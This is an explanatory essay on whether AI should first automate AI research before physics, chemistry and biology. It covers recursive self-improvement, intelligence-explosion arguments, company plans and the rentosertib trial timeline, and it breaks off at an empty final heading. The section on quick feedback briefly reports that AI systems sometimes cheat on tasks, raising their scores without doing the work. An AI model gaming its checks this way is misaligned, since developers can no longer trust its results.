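# Should AI be applied to AI research before the natural sciences? Recursive self-improvement and the order of applications

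## How AI systems are built, and what it means for AI to improve itself

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, which then contribute more. The idea dates from around 1960 and remained speculation for decades, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Some researchers and companies want AI to become strong at AI research first, so that it speeds up its own development, and to turn to the natural sciences afterwards.

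AI research here means the work of improving AI systems, from ideas and code to experiments, training and testing. The natural sciences are physics, chemistry and biology, along with the laboratory work and trials they depend on. They don't include mathematics, which needs no laboratory. Judging which should come first takes some knowledge of how AI systems are built and of the several things people mean when they say that AI improves itself.

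### From an idea to a finished model

The leading AI systems of 2026 are mostly large language models or were developed from them. According to a glossary from Harvard's Belfer Center, machine learning models learn patterns from data, whereas older programs followed fixed rules. A large language model learns from large collections of text, typically by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word.

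Work on a new model starts with an idea, such as a change to the network's structure or a better way to filter training text. A researcher codes it and tries it on a small model, because a full-size training run is too expensive for testing guesses. If the small model improves, the researcher extrapolates from that result to predict how the idea will work at full size. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, but that they may learn little from cheap experiments about what works in the largest models.

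Changes that survive go into the large training run, which developers call pretraining. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters (Meta's Llama models came in versions with 7 billion and 70 billion). *Understanding AI*, a software developer's explainer, compares training to a loop that shifts these numbers slightly on each pass. Someone has to collect and clean the training text first, because a model trained on poor text makes poor predictions. According to Chan and colleagues, the run can take three months or more.

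A newly pretrained model continues text but is not very good at following requests, so developers train it further. In instruction tuning, it learns from many examples of tasks with correct responses. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as programming problems, an automatic check grades the attempts, and training makes the kinds that succeed more likely. Developers then evaluate the model by testing what it can do and whether it is safe, and they use the results to help decide what to try next.

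Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes much the same sequence and adds that a problem at any stage can slow the whole process. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work by job instead. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide how to allocate computing time. Research engineers write the code, monitor experiments, fix bugs and assemble datasets. Toner and colleagues acknowledge that data on what the work consists of is scarce. A claim that AI does some percentage of AI research therefore means little unless it specifies which of these tasks it counts.

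A model's capability depends on compute, data and algorithmic efficiency. Compute is computing hardware and the running time on it. Developers use it for the main training run, for experiments, and for running finished models, which is called inference. Inference matters here because an AI system that does research needs compute to work. Data is whatever the model learns from, including internet text, demonstrations by human experts and, increasingly, material that models generate.

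*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency, the least familiar of these, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The paper measures this by the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut that amount by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. This figure is rough. It covers only text prediction, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that a fuller account would include what models can do with their training and how some gains depend on scale.

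### From Good to Yudkowsky

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) imagined a machine good enough to design a better machine. He predicted that an "explosion" would follow, after which "all the problems of science and technology will be handed over to machines". This early account of self-improvement already placed AI research before the natural sciences, the order now in dispute, though Good offered it as a forecast rather than as advice.

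I. J. Good gave the best-known form of the argument for an intelligence explosion in a paper that he finished in 1964 and published in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post that reprints the passage, includes a condition that quotations often drop: the machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The word "unquestionably" is doubtful, because a machine's ability to design a better one does not determine how long the next design will take.

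The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues say its origin is unclear but it plausibly began with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI at what was then the Singularity Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described a "seed AI" as one designed for "self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". He evidently distinguished self-improvement from the recursive kind. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes recursive self-improvement to be self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, as well as its performance at tasks.

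Yudkowsky pictured a single program that rewrites itself. For safety planning, he assumed that it would need no human input along the way and would reach superintelligence in weeks or hours. Present-day AI research instead involves companies with thousands of staff, large stocks of chips, automated tests and many AI systems at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that recursive improvement can happen in such an arrangement, even if no single AI rewrites itself, so long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Anyone who calls the process autonomous must then specify how much people still do, and where. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly uses "self" to mean only that the process feeds back into itself.

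### Four things that share a name

Definitions have multiplied since, and *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) collects six decades of them. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic use a strict one, reserving the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. They say no such system exists yet. Elsewhere, Clark distinguishes this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies speeds up and the gains compound. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the changes, and use the revised version for further work and further improvement. Cunningham and colleagues note that the loosest definitions, which require only that a technology contribute to its own improvement, would fit almost any technology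 in history.

Two people can thus agree on every fact and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. The broad sense is still useful, as long as whoever uses it states what share of the work the AI does. The bigger problem is treating the following four situations as one.

| Situation | Meaning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI helping with AI research | Any use of AI that speeds up AI research | How much depends on people |
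| Full automation | AI systems do all AI research, with no human labour needed | How fast the research then goes |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute | How long this lasts |
| Intelligence explosion | For Chan and colleagues, years of AI progress within months or less; for Cunningham and colleagues, capabilities that go to infinity in finite time | On the looser definition, where progress levels off |

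Full automation is less clearly defined than the table suggests. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to define "automatability", the point at which AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost. A company might reach that point and still employ people, because habits change slowly or regulation requires it. Ajeya Cotra, whom Cunningham quotes, describes stages. At "adequacy", a field that lost all its human workers would still produce something. At "parity", losing the AIs would slow the field more than losing the humans. At "supremacy", output would rise if the humans left. A company at adequacy could literally do AI research without any humans, but only very slowly.

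Even good automated researchers may not accelerate AI progress. Suppose a company has handed all its AI research to AI workers and its stock of chips never grows. Assume for simplicity that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips support twice as much research, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. Ideas may also get harder to find, as they have in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before, progress slows, because the workforce only doubles each time. The second doubling takes 18 months and the third takes 27. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as much work as the last, progress speeds up, and the intervals shrink from 12 months to 9 and then to just under 7.

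So whether automation leads to an explosion also depends on how quickly the problems get harder compared with how quickly the workforce grows, which economists describe with growth equations. Cunningham and colleagues cite Good as someone who thought full automation was enough, and reply that diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent the explosion. A bottleneck is an input or step whose scarcity limits overall progress, however abundant everything else becomes. In the imaginary company, it might be the compute for experiments.

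Conversely, self-sustaining acceleration does not require full automation, because its definition only holds human labour constant. A research staff of fixed size could in principle make faster progress each year if its AI tools improved quickly enough, even while people still did essential parts of the work. By the same definition, rapid progress while companies are adding chips and researchers does not prove self-sustaining acceleration, since the added inputs may explain the progress.

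Progress can also accelerate forever without exploding in the strict sense of becoming infinite in finite time. In the example with shrinking intervals, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so the infinite series would fit into 48 months. That meets the strict definition, though nothing physical could follow the curve to its end. If the intervals instead ran 12 months, 6, 4, 3 and so on, progress would keep speeding up without becoming infinite on any date. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this distinction in 2019, between growth rates that rise without bound but stay finite at every moment and output that becomes infinite in finite time. For most practical purposes, Chan and colleagues' looser sense is better, because a society that gets several years of AI progress in a few months has much the same problem on either curve.

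### Getting better at a task and getting better at improving

AI improves itself when a gain in its abilities speeds up the work of making further improvements. For example, a system might learn to tell which of ten proposed changes to a training method will work. The next version would then arrive sooner, and if it were even better at choosing among proposals, the one after that would arrive sooner still. A system that learns to predict the shapes of proteins more accurately helps biologists, but the people building the next version have the same work to do as before.

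The test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next one. Existing experiments differ a good deal on this test. A method called ADAS searches for better designs for AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools, but its search procedure stays fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code, tests the result, and keeps an archive of variants, so that an edited agent carries out later rounds of editing. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that could rewrite any part of itself if it first proved that the change was beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests instead of proof. Another system, Hyperagents, can also revise the component that makes the improvements.

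These systems are small, and the evidence from them is modest. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, conclude that AI systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that reliable acceleration remains unproven. In a separate survey with the same main title, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. Nearly all of them concerned what the survey calls bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external measure of quality. Chen and colleagues reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that also change the criteria or machinery of improvement, which is a stricter definition than most. They acknowledge that the survey can't cover what companies leave unpublished, though the most advanced work happens inside companies.

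### Software and hardware

AI could speed up its own development through better software or hardware, but software improvements can take effect much sooner. Software here includes algorithms, code, training data and the way a company organises its research. Chan and colleagues observe that a developer can put an AI system with improved software back to work on research almost immediately. New hardware depends on manufacturing and construction that take years. If an AI system finds a way to run on half the computing power, its developer can run twice as many copies on the same chips within days. A chip design that is twice as good is no use for this until someone has manufactured the chip in quantity and installed it in data centres.

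Engineers have long used computers with better chips to design the next chips, but the speed of manufacturing has limited this feedback loop. Much of the recent debate therefore concerns what Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a 2025 paper, called a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems become dramatically more capable through software improvements alone. In the mechanism Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett described the same year, AI systems working as researchers on a fixed stock of compute look for better versions of their own algorithms. Those better algorithms allow the same machines to run more AI researchers, which look for further improvements.

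Software improvements also face delays, however. A technique that makes an existing model cheaper to run helps immediately, but a new pretraining method yields nothing usable until a training run finishes, which can take months. Developers can shorten the wait by training an existing model further or by using more efficient methods to shorten training runs. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much either approach can reduce the delay.

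## The argument for putting AI research first

Faster AI research would not by itself give biologists a reason to wait. The advice to apply AI to AI research before the natural sciences rests on five premises:

1. AI can take over AI research sooner than it can take over laboratory science.
2. Automating AI research would greatly accelerate AI progress.
3. The AI systems that result would be better at the natural sciences.
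4. Science would lose less by waiting for those systems than it would gain from them.
5. The risks are acceptable.

If all five hold, developers should make AI strong at AI research before they apply it to the natural sciences.

The first three premises are empirical forecasts. The fourth is partly a forecast, because it depends on how long science would be delayed and how much faster it would then go, and partly a value judgement. Someone who is ill now may die during the delay, while many of the people who benefit from better systems will fall ill later, and we can't settle by measurement how to weigh one group against the other. The fifth is mostly a value judgement. Two people who agree that there is a 5% chance of disaster can still disagree about whether that is too high and who has the right to accept it for everyone else.

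An argument that needs several premises is less certain than any one of them. If each of the three forecasts has an 80% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 51%. The forecasts are probably not independent, so this figure is only an illustration. How much a false premise weakens the argument also depends on what "first" means.

### What "first" could mean

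None of the people discussed below proposes the strongest version of the argument, that nobody should apply AI to physics, chemistry or biology until AI has taken over AI research. That policy would be strange, because it would have ruled out AlphaFold 2. The AI company DeepMind used this program in 2020 to solve the fifty-year-old problem of predicting protein structures, as described in the introduction to Hassabis and Manyika's 2026 conversation in the journal *Daedalus*.

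A more moderate conclusion is that AI research should get priority for scarce compute and staff. A chip can't test a new training method and simulate a molecule at the same time, and an engineer writing practice problems in programming has less time to write them in chemistry. Companies have to decide how to divide these resources, even if they don't think of it as choosing the order of applications.

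Resources taken from AI research would not necessarily go to science. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but a larger allocation to experiments on other models made up about 85% of the loss. This is one week at one company, but it suggests that slowing AI research would not by itself speed up biology.

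The weakest conclusion is that AI research will be automated before the natural sciences because it is easier to automate. Someone can accept this prediction while wishing it were false, and it is compatible with every chemist using AI as much as possible in the meantime. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from quoting people who predict this order as if they recommended it.

### If a premise is false

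In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, AI policy writer Dean Ball describes what someone must believe to expect substantial automation of AI research soon. They must believe that the work consists largely of tasks such as optimising software, testing training methods and building interfaces, that much of this amounts to software engineering, and that models are already fairly good at it. They must also believe what AI companies' staff say about their plans and about how much of their code AI writes. Ball found all of this reasonable in February 2026, although he thought models still often failed to come up with interesting hypotheses. He also expected disputes over which projects get compute to be much harder to automate than coding, because people settle them by argument and office politics.

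The premise also depends on laboratory science being harder to automate than AI research. If the two turn out to be equally easy, AI research won't be automated first by default. There could still be a case for giving it priority, because a company able to automate either one might choose the one that speeds up its later work. But if AI research takes much longer to automate than people expect, putting it first delays science for longer and becomes harder to defend.

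The claim that automation would greatly accelerate AI progress matters more. If it is false, AI research is one useful application among many, with no special reason to come first. Ball describes a wide range of possible outcomes, starting from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He takes the remark to mean that an AI company's efficiency improves by about 400% a year, so that the same compute yields a model four times better. If gains grew in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many would bring 4,000% a year, which Ball considers unlikely. Automated researchers might instead double the rate to 800%, or raise it by a fifth to 480%. If the rate rose only to 480%, there would be little reason to delay applying AI to the natural sciences. AI research might still be the first kind of research that AI automates, but that would not be a reason to give it priority.

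Suppose instead that AI progress does accelerate, but the new systems are good mainly at training other AI systems. This might happen if they get plenty of practice at programming and very little at interpreting failed experiments in cell biology. Even a dramatic acceleration of this kind could be useless to a biologist. AI companies might give it priority for commercial reasons, but they could no longer say they were doing it for the sake of science. More plausibly, the gains would carry over to some fields and not others, so the right order would differ from field to field. A theoretical physicist who works mostly with equations might do well to wait for a better system, while someone running a clinical trial might gain little from one.

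If the losses from waiting outweigh the gains, scientists should start using AI now. AI research can continue at the same time, since one holds back the other only where they compete for the same resources. The argument also has to include an end to the waiting. Otherwise, the prospect of a better system next year would always justify another delay.

If the risks are unacceptable, the advice to put AI research first fails even if the other four premises are true, because the process is too dangerous to run however much it would benefit science. The prediction that AI research will come first could still be right. If AI research is easier to automate, it may be automated first even if it shouldn't be, and the prediction would then serve as a warning.

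### Hassabis and the two-step mission

The mission of DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010, is probably the best-known statement that AI should come before everything else. Hassabis has repeated it for years with small variations. In an early talk at a Google event, reported by IBTimes UK, he gave it as "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else". He also compared the company, which he said had more than 100 research scientists, to the Apollo programme. Much later, he described the founders' original aim in nearly the same words, according to Business Chief's *Inside Google Deepmind's CEO's Plans For The Future of AI*.

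Hassabis was arguing for an order in which people would first build general-purpose learning machines, and the machines would then help with other problems. He did not propose that AI should do the first step. The motto therefore supports the claim that better AI leads to better science, but it has no bearing on whether AI would accelerate its own development, since a company could follow it fully without any recursive self-improvement.

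DeepMind also turned to science before finishing the first step. AlphaFold 2, a specialised program, arrived well before anyone had "solved intelligence" in Hassabis's sense. *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (Hassabis, 2019) describes the mission as answering the world's biggest questions by understanding and recreating intelligence, which leaves room for doing some of both at once. James Manyika's introduction to the *Daedalus* conversation describes using AI to solve problems in science as Hassabis's ultimate goal all along. DeepMind's history thus fits a loose priority for AI research at most, since its most celebrated scientific result came from turning to biology early.

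### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a long essay of June 2024 that automating AI research alone is enough to set off an intelligence explosion. "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research," he wrote in the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. He was answering people who doubt that AI will transform the world because robots are clumsy and biology requires laboratory work and experiments on people. He replied that an AI researcher's job can be done on a computer: read the literature, think of an idea, code an experiment, interpret the result and repeat.

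Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, backed this with a calculation. He expected AI companies to have the equivalent of tens of millions of A100s, a type of Nvidia chip, by 2027. Using the prices of the time to convert chips into text, he estimated that they could generate about a trillion tokens an hour. He guessed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the chips could match about 170 million people, which he rounded to 200 million. He set aside half the chips for experiments, which left enough for 100 million automated researchers, compared with the few hundred people then doing such work at a leading company.

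Aschenbrenner did not think that progress would speed up in proportion, because the automated researchers would have to share a limited amount of compute for experiments, which he called the most important bottleneck. He settled on a tenfold acceleration, which would compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. At the rate he assumed, roughly threefold a year, this means a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. The tenfold figure is his judgement, not a result of the calculation. He thought that so many researchers, with better intuitions and fewer bugs, would surely use the same compute ten times as well. Counting tokens also doesn't measure the quality of the thinking.

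The natural sciences come afterwards in this forecast. AI systems far beyond human ability would first remove whatever weaknesses kept them from other intellectual work, then solve the algorithmic problems of robotics, and then do what Aschenbrenner called a century's worth of research and development within years. He expected robotics to delay this by a few years at most. On his schedule, superintelligence arrives around the end of the 2020s and the scientific boom fills the 2030s. The argument depends heavily on this short schedule. If automation came ten years later, the same order would be much harder on people who need new medicines now.

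Aschenbrenner predicted this order but did not recommend that science wait. He argued in a footnote that if AI research is easier to automate than biology research, an intelligence explosion might come before AI can help people develop extreme biological weapons. In that case, the world shouldn't count on a biological accident or attack as a warning before AI becomes much more powerful. This conclusion depends only on AI research being easier to automate, so it matters just as much if putting AI research first is a bad idea.

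Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly predicts that AI able to replace human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade, and it calls on institutions to prepare. It also argues that superintelligence can't be relied on to solve all the resulting problems, because some of the dangers would come before a trustworthy superintelligence exists.

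### The company in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that chooses to make its models especially good at AI research. The company wants to beat its Chinese and American competitors, not to cure diseases, and it expects to move faster as it automates more of its own research.

A footnote gives three reasons why OpenBrain's model Agent-1 is good at AI research. OpenBrain deliberately focuses on this skill, it can train the model on its own large stock of code, and computers can easily check code and provide feedback. Only the first is a decision about priorities. The other two would make AI research come early even at a company with no preference about the order, so the story mixes the moderate conclusion with the weakest one.

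"AI 2027" tracks the acceleration with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 by June and 50 by September. The multiplier includes the time experiments take but leaves out growth in compute, which accounts for about half of AI progress at the start. A tenfold multiplier therefore speeds up overall progress only about fivefold. By the end of 2027, an AI system in the story is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

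OpenBrain also keeps its best systems to itself. In January 2027 it decides not to release Agent-2, partly because of the dangers and partly to concentrate on its own AI research. The public gets a smaller version of the next model in July. Outside scientists lose access to the best AI for a while. Science could realistically end up waiting this way, because a company can cause the delay without deciding anything about science.

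The *AI 2027* website describes the scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation", and its authors prefer the ending in which the company slows down to the one in which it keeps racing. They added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), one of the authors explained that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. A detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, so the order of events deserves more weight than the months.

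### A company built on the order

Recursive Superintelligence comes closest to adopting the whole argument as a business plan. The start-up announced itself in 2026 with $650 million in funding and plans to start with AI that improves AI, then expand into other scientific fields, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by GV, one of its main investors, describes the same sequence. Richard Socher, the company's chief executive, had explained his reasoning in January in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026): "AI is code, and AI can code." He said that if the company can correctly close the loop of AI improving AI, it can automate the scientific method. He repeated the point in July, when Amazon announced a $410 million agreement to supply computing services for the work.

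Socher argues for putting AI research first, but his slogan that AI is code supports only part of that argument. It is a good reason to think that AI can work on AI, but no reason to think that the same loop will work on a cell culture, where somebody has to grow the cells and the result may take weeks. His argument also needs the gains to carry over to the natural sciences, and the phrase "the scientific method" makes that assumption look smaller than it is. Investors' pages and funding announcements are also unlikely to include doubts.

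Jeff Clune, another co-founder, has at least addressed the risks in public. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he writes that the technology carries tremendous risks and that he has lost sleep over whether to work on it, but he went ahead. His decision shows that someone can take the risks seriously and still accept them, though a company's founder cannot accept them on other people's behalf.

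### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI has a similar but broader plan. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reported for MIT Technology Review that the company was reorganising its research around this goal. The system that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described to Heaven is meant to work on problems in physics and biology as well as on AI.

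Pachocki also explained why OpenAI wasn't giving priority to an automated mathematician. He said the company could probably build one, but it had more urgent things to do and was concentrating on research that matters in the real world. This reasoning puts one application of AI behind others, but it is a poor argument for putting AI research ahead of the natural sciences, because a preference for real-world usefulness could just as well favour biology.

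OpenAI's other statements are mixed on which should come first. When it published its roadmap in October 2025, it said that the "research intern" due by September 2026 would speed up human scientific research, as The Decoder reported. In December 2025, it advertised an event for its science programme with the ambition to "compress 25 years of scientific progress into 5", according to OpenAI's forum. The company was pursuing AI research and the natural sciences at the same time, while other companies went straight to laboratory science.

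OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the intern goal. By then it was describing the automated researcher more narrowly, as a system to advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. (Deep learning is the method behind today's AI models, and alignment is the work of making them do what people intend.) OpenAI's two main reasons for building the system were that automated research could make advanced AI cheaper and that it could help solve alignment and build defences against dangerous AI systems.

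The alignment reason changes the role of risk in the argument for putting AI research first. In the version with five premises, risk counts against doing so, and the benefits to science have to outweigh it. If automated researchers can make AI safer, reducing risk becomes a reason to put AI research first, even for someone who doubts that science will gain much. This works only if safety research keeps pace with the rest of AI research, and OpenAI says that it can't assume this. OpenAI adds that its reasons for building an automated researcher do not mean that rapid recursive self-improvement is "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". Fortune (2026) reported that Pachocki was himself warning about the dangers that month. OpenAI has set a date of March 2028 for the automated researcher, but it has not committed itself to the rapid self-improvement that would be the special reason to put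 AI research first.

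## How research on AI differs from research in physics, chemistry and biology

The first premise is that AI can take over AI research sooner than it can take over laboratory science. Chan and colleagues think AI may well take over AI research before most other work, because this research is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success, and because AI companies have unmatched data on their own working methods. They add that automating it would give a company a major advantage over its competitors, which explains why companies will try hard but doesn't make the task easier. The difficulty of automating research also depends on how long an experiment takes and what it costs.

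### What an experiment takes

An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method can train one small model with the change and another without it, then compare their scores. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that Chan and colleagues use in one of their estimates, involves runs of up to eight hours. An eight-hour experiment on eight chips would cost $192 if each chip rented for $3 an hour, a price assumed here for illustration. *From AGI to ASI*, a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, estimates that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. The costs of laboratory animals and hospital staff don't fall nearly that fast.

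Experiments in the natural sciences vary much more in length. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) gives typical durations for experiments on cells, animals and people. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly quick experiment in which robots made quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals that glow. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) gives the schedule of a very slow one, the final trial of the lung drug rentosertib.

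| Experiment | Time to a result | Main cost | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small AI training experiment | Up to about 8 hours | About $200 of computing, on the assumptions above | Score on a fixed test |
| Full-size AI training run | 3 months or more | Thousands of chips for the whole period | Scores on many tests, then performance in use |
| Making quantum dots in a plate of 96 small wells | 8 hours of heating, plus preparation | Robots, instruments and chemicals | Brightness at a chosen wavelength |
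| Cell study | Days or weeks | Materials and skilled staff | Changes in the cells, often noisy |
| Animal study | Months or more | Animals and their care | Changes in an animal version of the disease |
| Final trial of rentosertib | 39 months, as planned | 320 patients at about 50 sites | Safety and benefit compared with a placebo |
| Second run of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator | 2015 to 2018 | A machine that cost billions of dollars | Statistical patterns in particle collisions |

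While the rentosertib trial runs, an AI researcher could complete more than 3,500 eight-hour experiments, each of which could build on the result of the one before.

A small training experiment requires no manual work. An AI system can write the code, start the run and read the result on the same computer, then repeat the run with only one setting changed. In most laboratories, somebody has to prepare the samples, move them between instruments and check for faults such as leaking seals. Experiments on cells are also harder to repeat exactly, because no two batches are quite identical.

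The fields also differ in their data. An AI company's computers can log the code, settings and outcome of every experiment, including the failures that scientists seldom publish. Amodei says the quality of data is a bigger problem in biology than the quantity. He once collected large sets of protein measurements, but often couldn't tell from them which cells the proteins came from, or which part of the cell. In particle physics the problem is quantity, because physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.

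AlphaFold 2 is the best-known exception. Biologists had spent decades measuring protein structures and depositing them in a public database, so the program had good examples to learn from and a clear test of its predictions. AI can do well early in a natural science that has both.

### Why quick feedback matters for training

AI companies increasingly improve their models by reinforcement learning. According to Chan and colleagues, they may come to depend on it because the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028, and because human experts may struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that outperform them. In mathematics and programming, models have avoided both problems by generating their own attempts and learning from automatic checks. Whether this works in other fields depends on how quickly and cheaply someone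 can check an attempt.

Suppose a model needs 100,000 graded attempts to learn a skill, and its developer can check 1,000 at a time. If each check takes a minute, as it might for a short program, checking them all takes 100 minutes. If each check is a two-week experiment on cells, it takes almost four years, even with a laboratory big enough to run 1,000 such experiments at once.

Noise widens the gap. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of repeats, so halving it takes four times as many experiments. A long project also involves many decisions and may end in a single success or failure, which gives the model little information about which decisions were good. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise contrast mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing,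 with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

AI research has another advantage. According to Chan and colleagues, AI agents can rapidly test changes and identify which ones accelerate their own progress, so the skill a company trains is close to the skill it wants. But automatic checks can be wrong. Chan and colleagues also report that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks. A model that finds a way to raise its score without doing the work will learn to do that instead, and fast feedback speeds up this learning too.

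### Rentosertib, from target to trial

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars and stiffens the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, the protein TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. Because AI was involved from the start, the drug's history is a good test of what better reasoning can speed up.

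*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the early steps. Insilico's software ranked possible targets using measurements of patients' tissue, maps of how genes interact, and the text of papers, grant applications and trial records. TNIK came first among the proteins of its class, though nobody had studied it as a target for this disease. To test the software, the researchers trained it only on data from before a certain date and checked whether it could predict which targets the drug industry later took up. This test gives a quick score, but it measures what drug companies find promising, which is only loosely related to what cures people.

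A second program then generated molecules to fit a pocket in the TNIK protein, and chemists made and tested some of them. The early molecules bound strongly to TNIK, but they dissolved poorly and liver extracts broke them down too quickly. Another stage of design and testing produced rentosertib. Choosing the target and arriving at a candidate drug took roughly 18 months.

Insilico Medicine (2026) says early drug discovery usually takes two and a half to four years, so AI may have saved one to two and a half years. The company says it typically makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per programme. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, a review of the field, gives an estimated cost of about $150,000 for this stage of rentosertib's development, but warns that such figures come from the industry itself.

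Next, a Phase 1 trial with 78 healthy volunteers checked the drug's safety. A Phase 2a trial then tested it for 12 weeks on 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Patients on the highest once-daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air in one breath than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because each of the trial's four groups had only about 18 patients. Insilico announced the Phase 3 trial in July 2026 and planned to enrol the first patient that September.

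Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that AI speeds up the work before trials, but that once they begin "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Proffitt reports that the company expects to enrol the last patient in November 2028, have initial results in December 2029 and win approval in September 2030. Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019, so the whole process would take about ten years and nine months. The stage that AI shortened accounts for 14% of that time. Even if AI had produced the same molecule instantly, patients would still wait more than nine years on the same trial schedule.

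Better reasoning could shorten some of the rest. Enrolling patients takes up 26 of the Phase 3 trial's 39 months, at a planned rate of about one new patient per site every four months. An AI system that searched hospital records for eligible patients might speed this up, if the hospitals and the patients agreed.

A more effective drug would also need a smaller trial. Other things being equal, the number of patients needed to detect a benefit is inversely proportional to the square of the benefit's size, so a drug with twice the benefit would need about 80 patients instead of 320. Enrolling them at the same rate would take six or seven months, but a trial that small might miss rare side effects. Amodei similarly blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work, and notes that COVID vaccines, which worked very well, were approved in nine months.

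Insilico has also saved time by deciding to skip a Phase 2b trial in China and go directly to Phase 3, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. AI had little to do with this, and the larger Phase 3 trial now starts with less evidence behind it.

Each patient's year of treatment is much harder to shorten. Researchers might find an early sign, such as a protein in the blood, that reliably predicts how a patient's lungs will be a year later. But to show that it does, they would have to follow patients for a full year at least once.

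The long wait also affects how AI systems can learn to choose targets. Insilico's software picked TNIK in 2019, and results from the first large test of that choice will arrive in December 2029. A developer training a model on such outcomes would get one result in ten years. Running many programmes in parallel would provide more results, but none would arrive sooner.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

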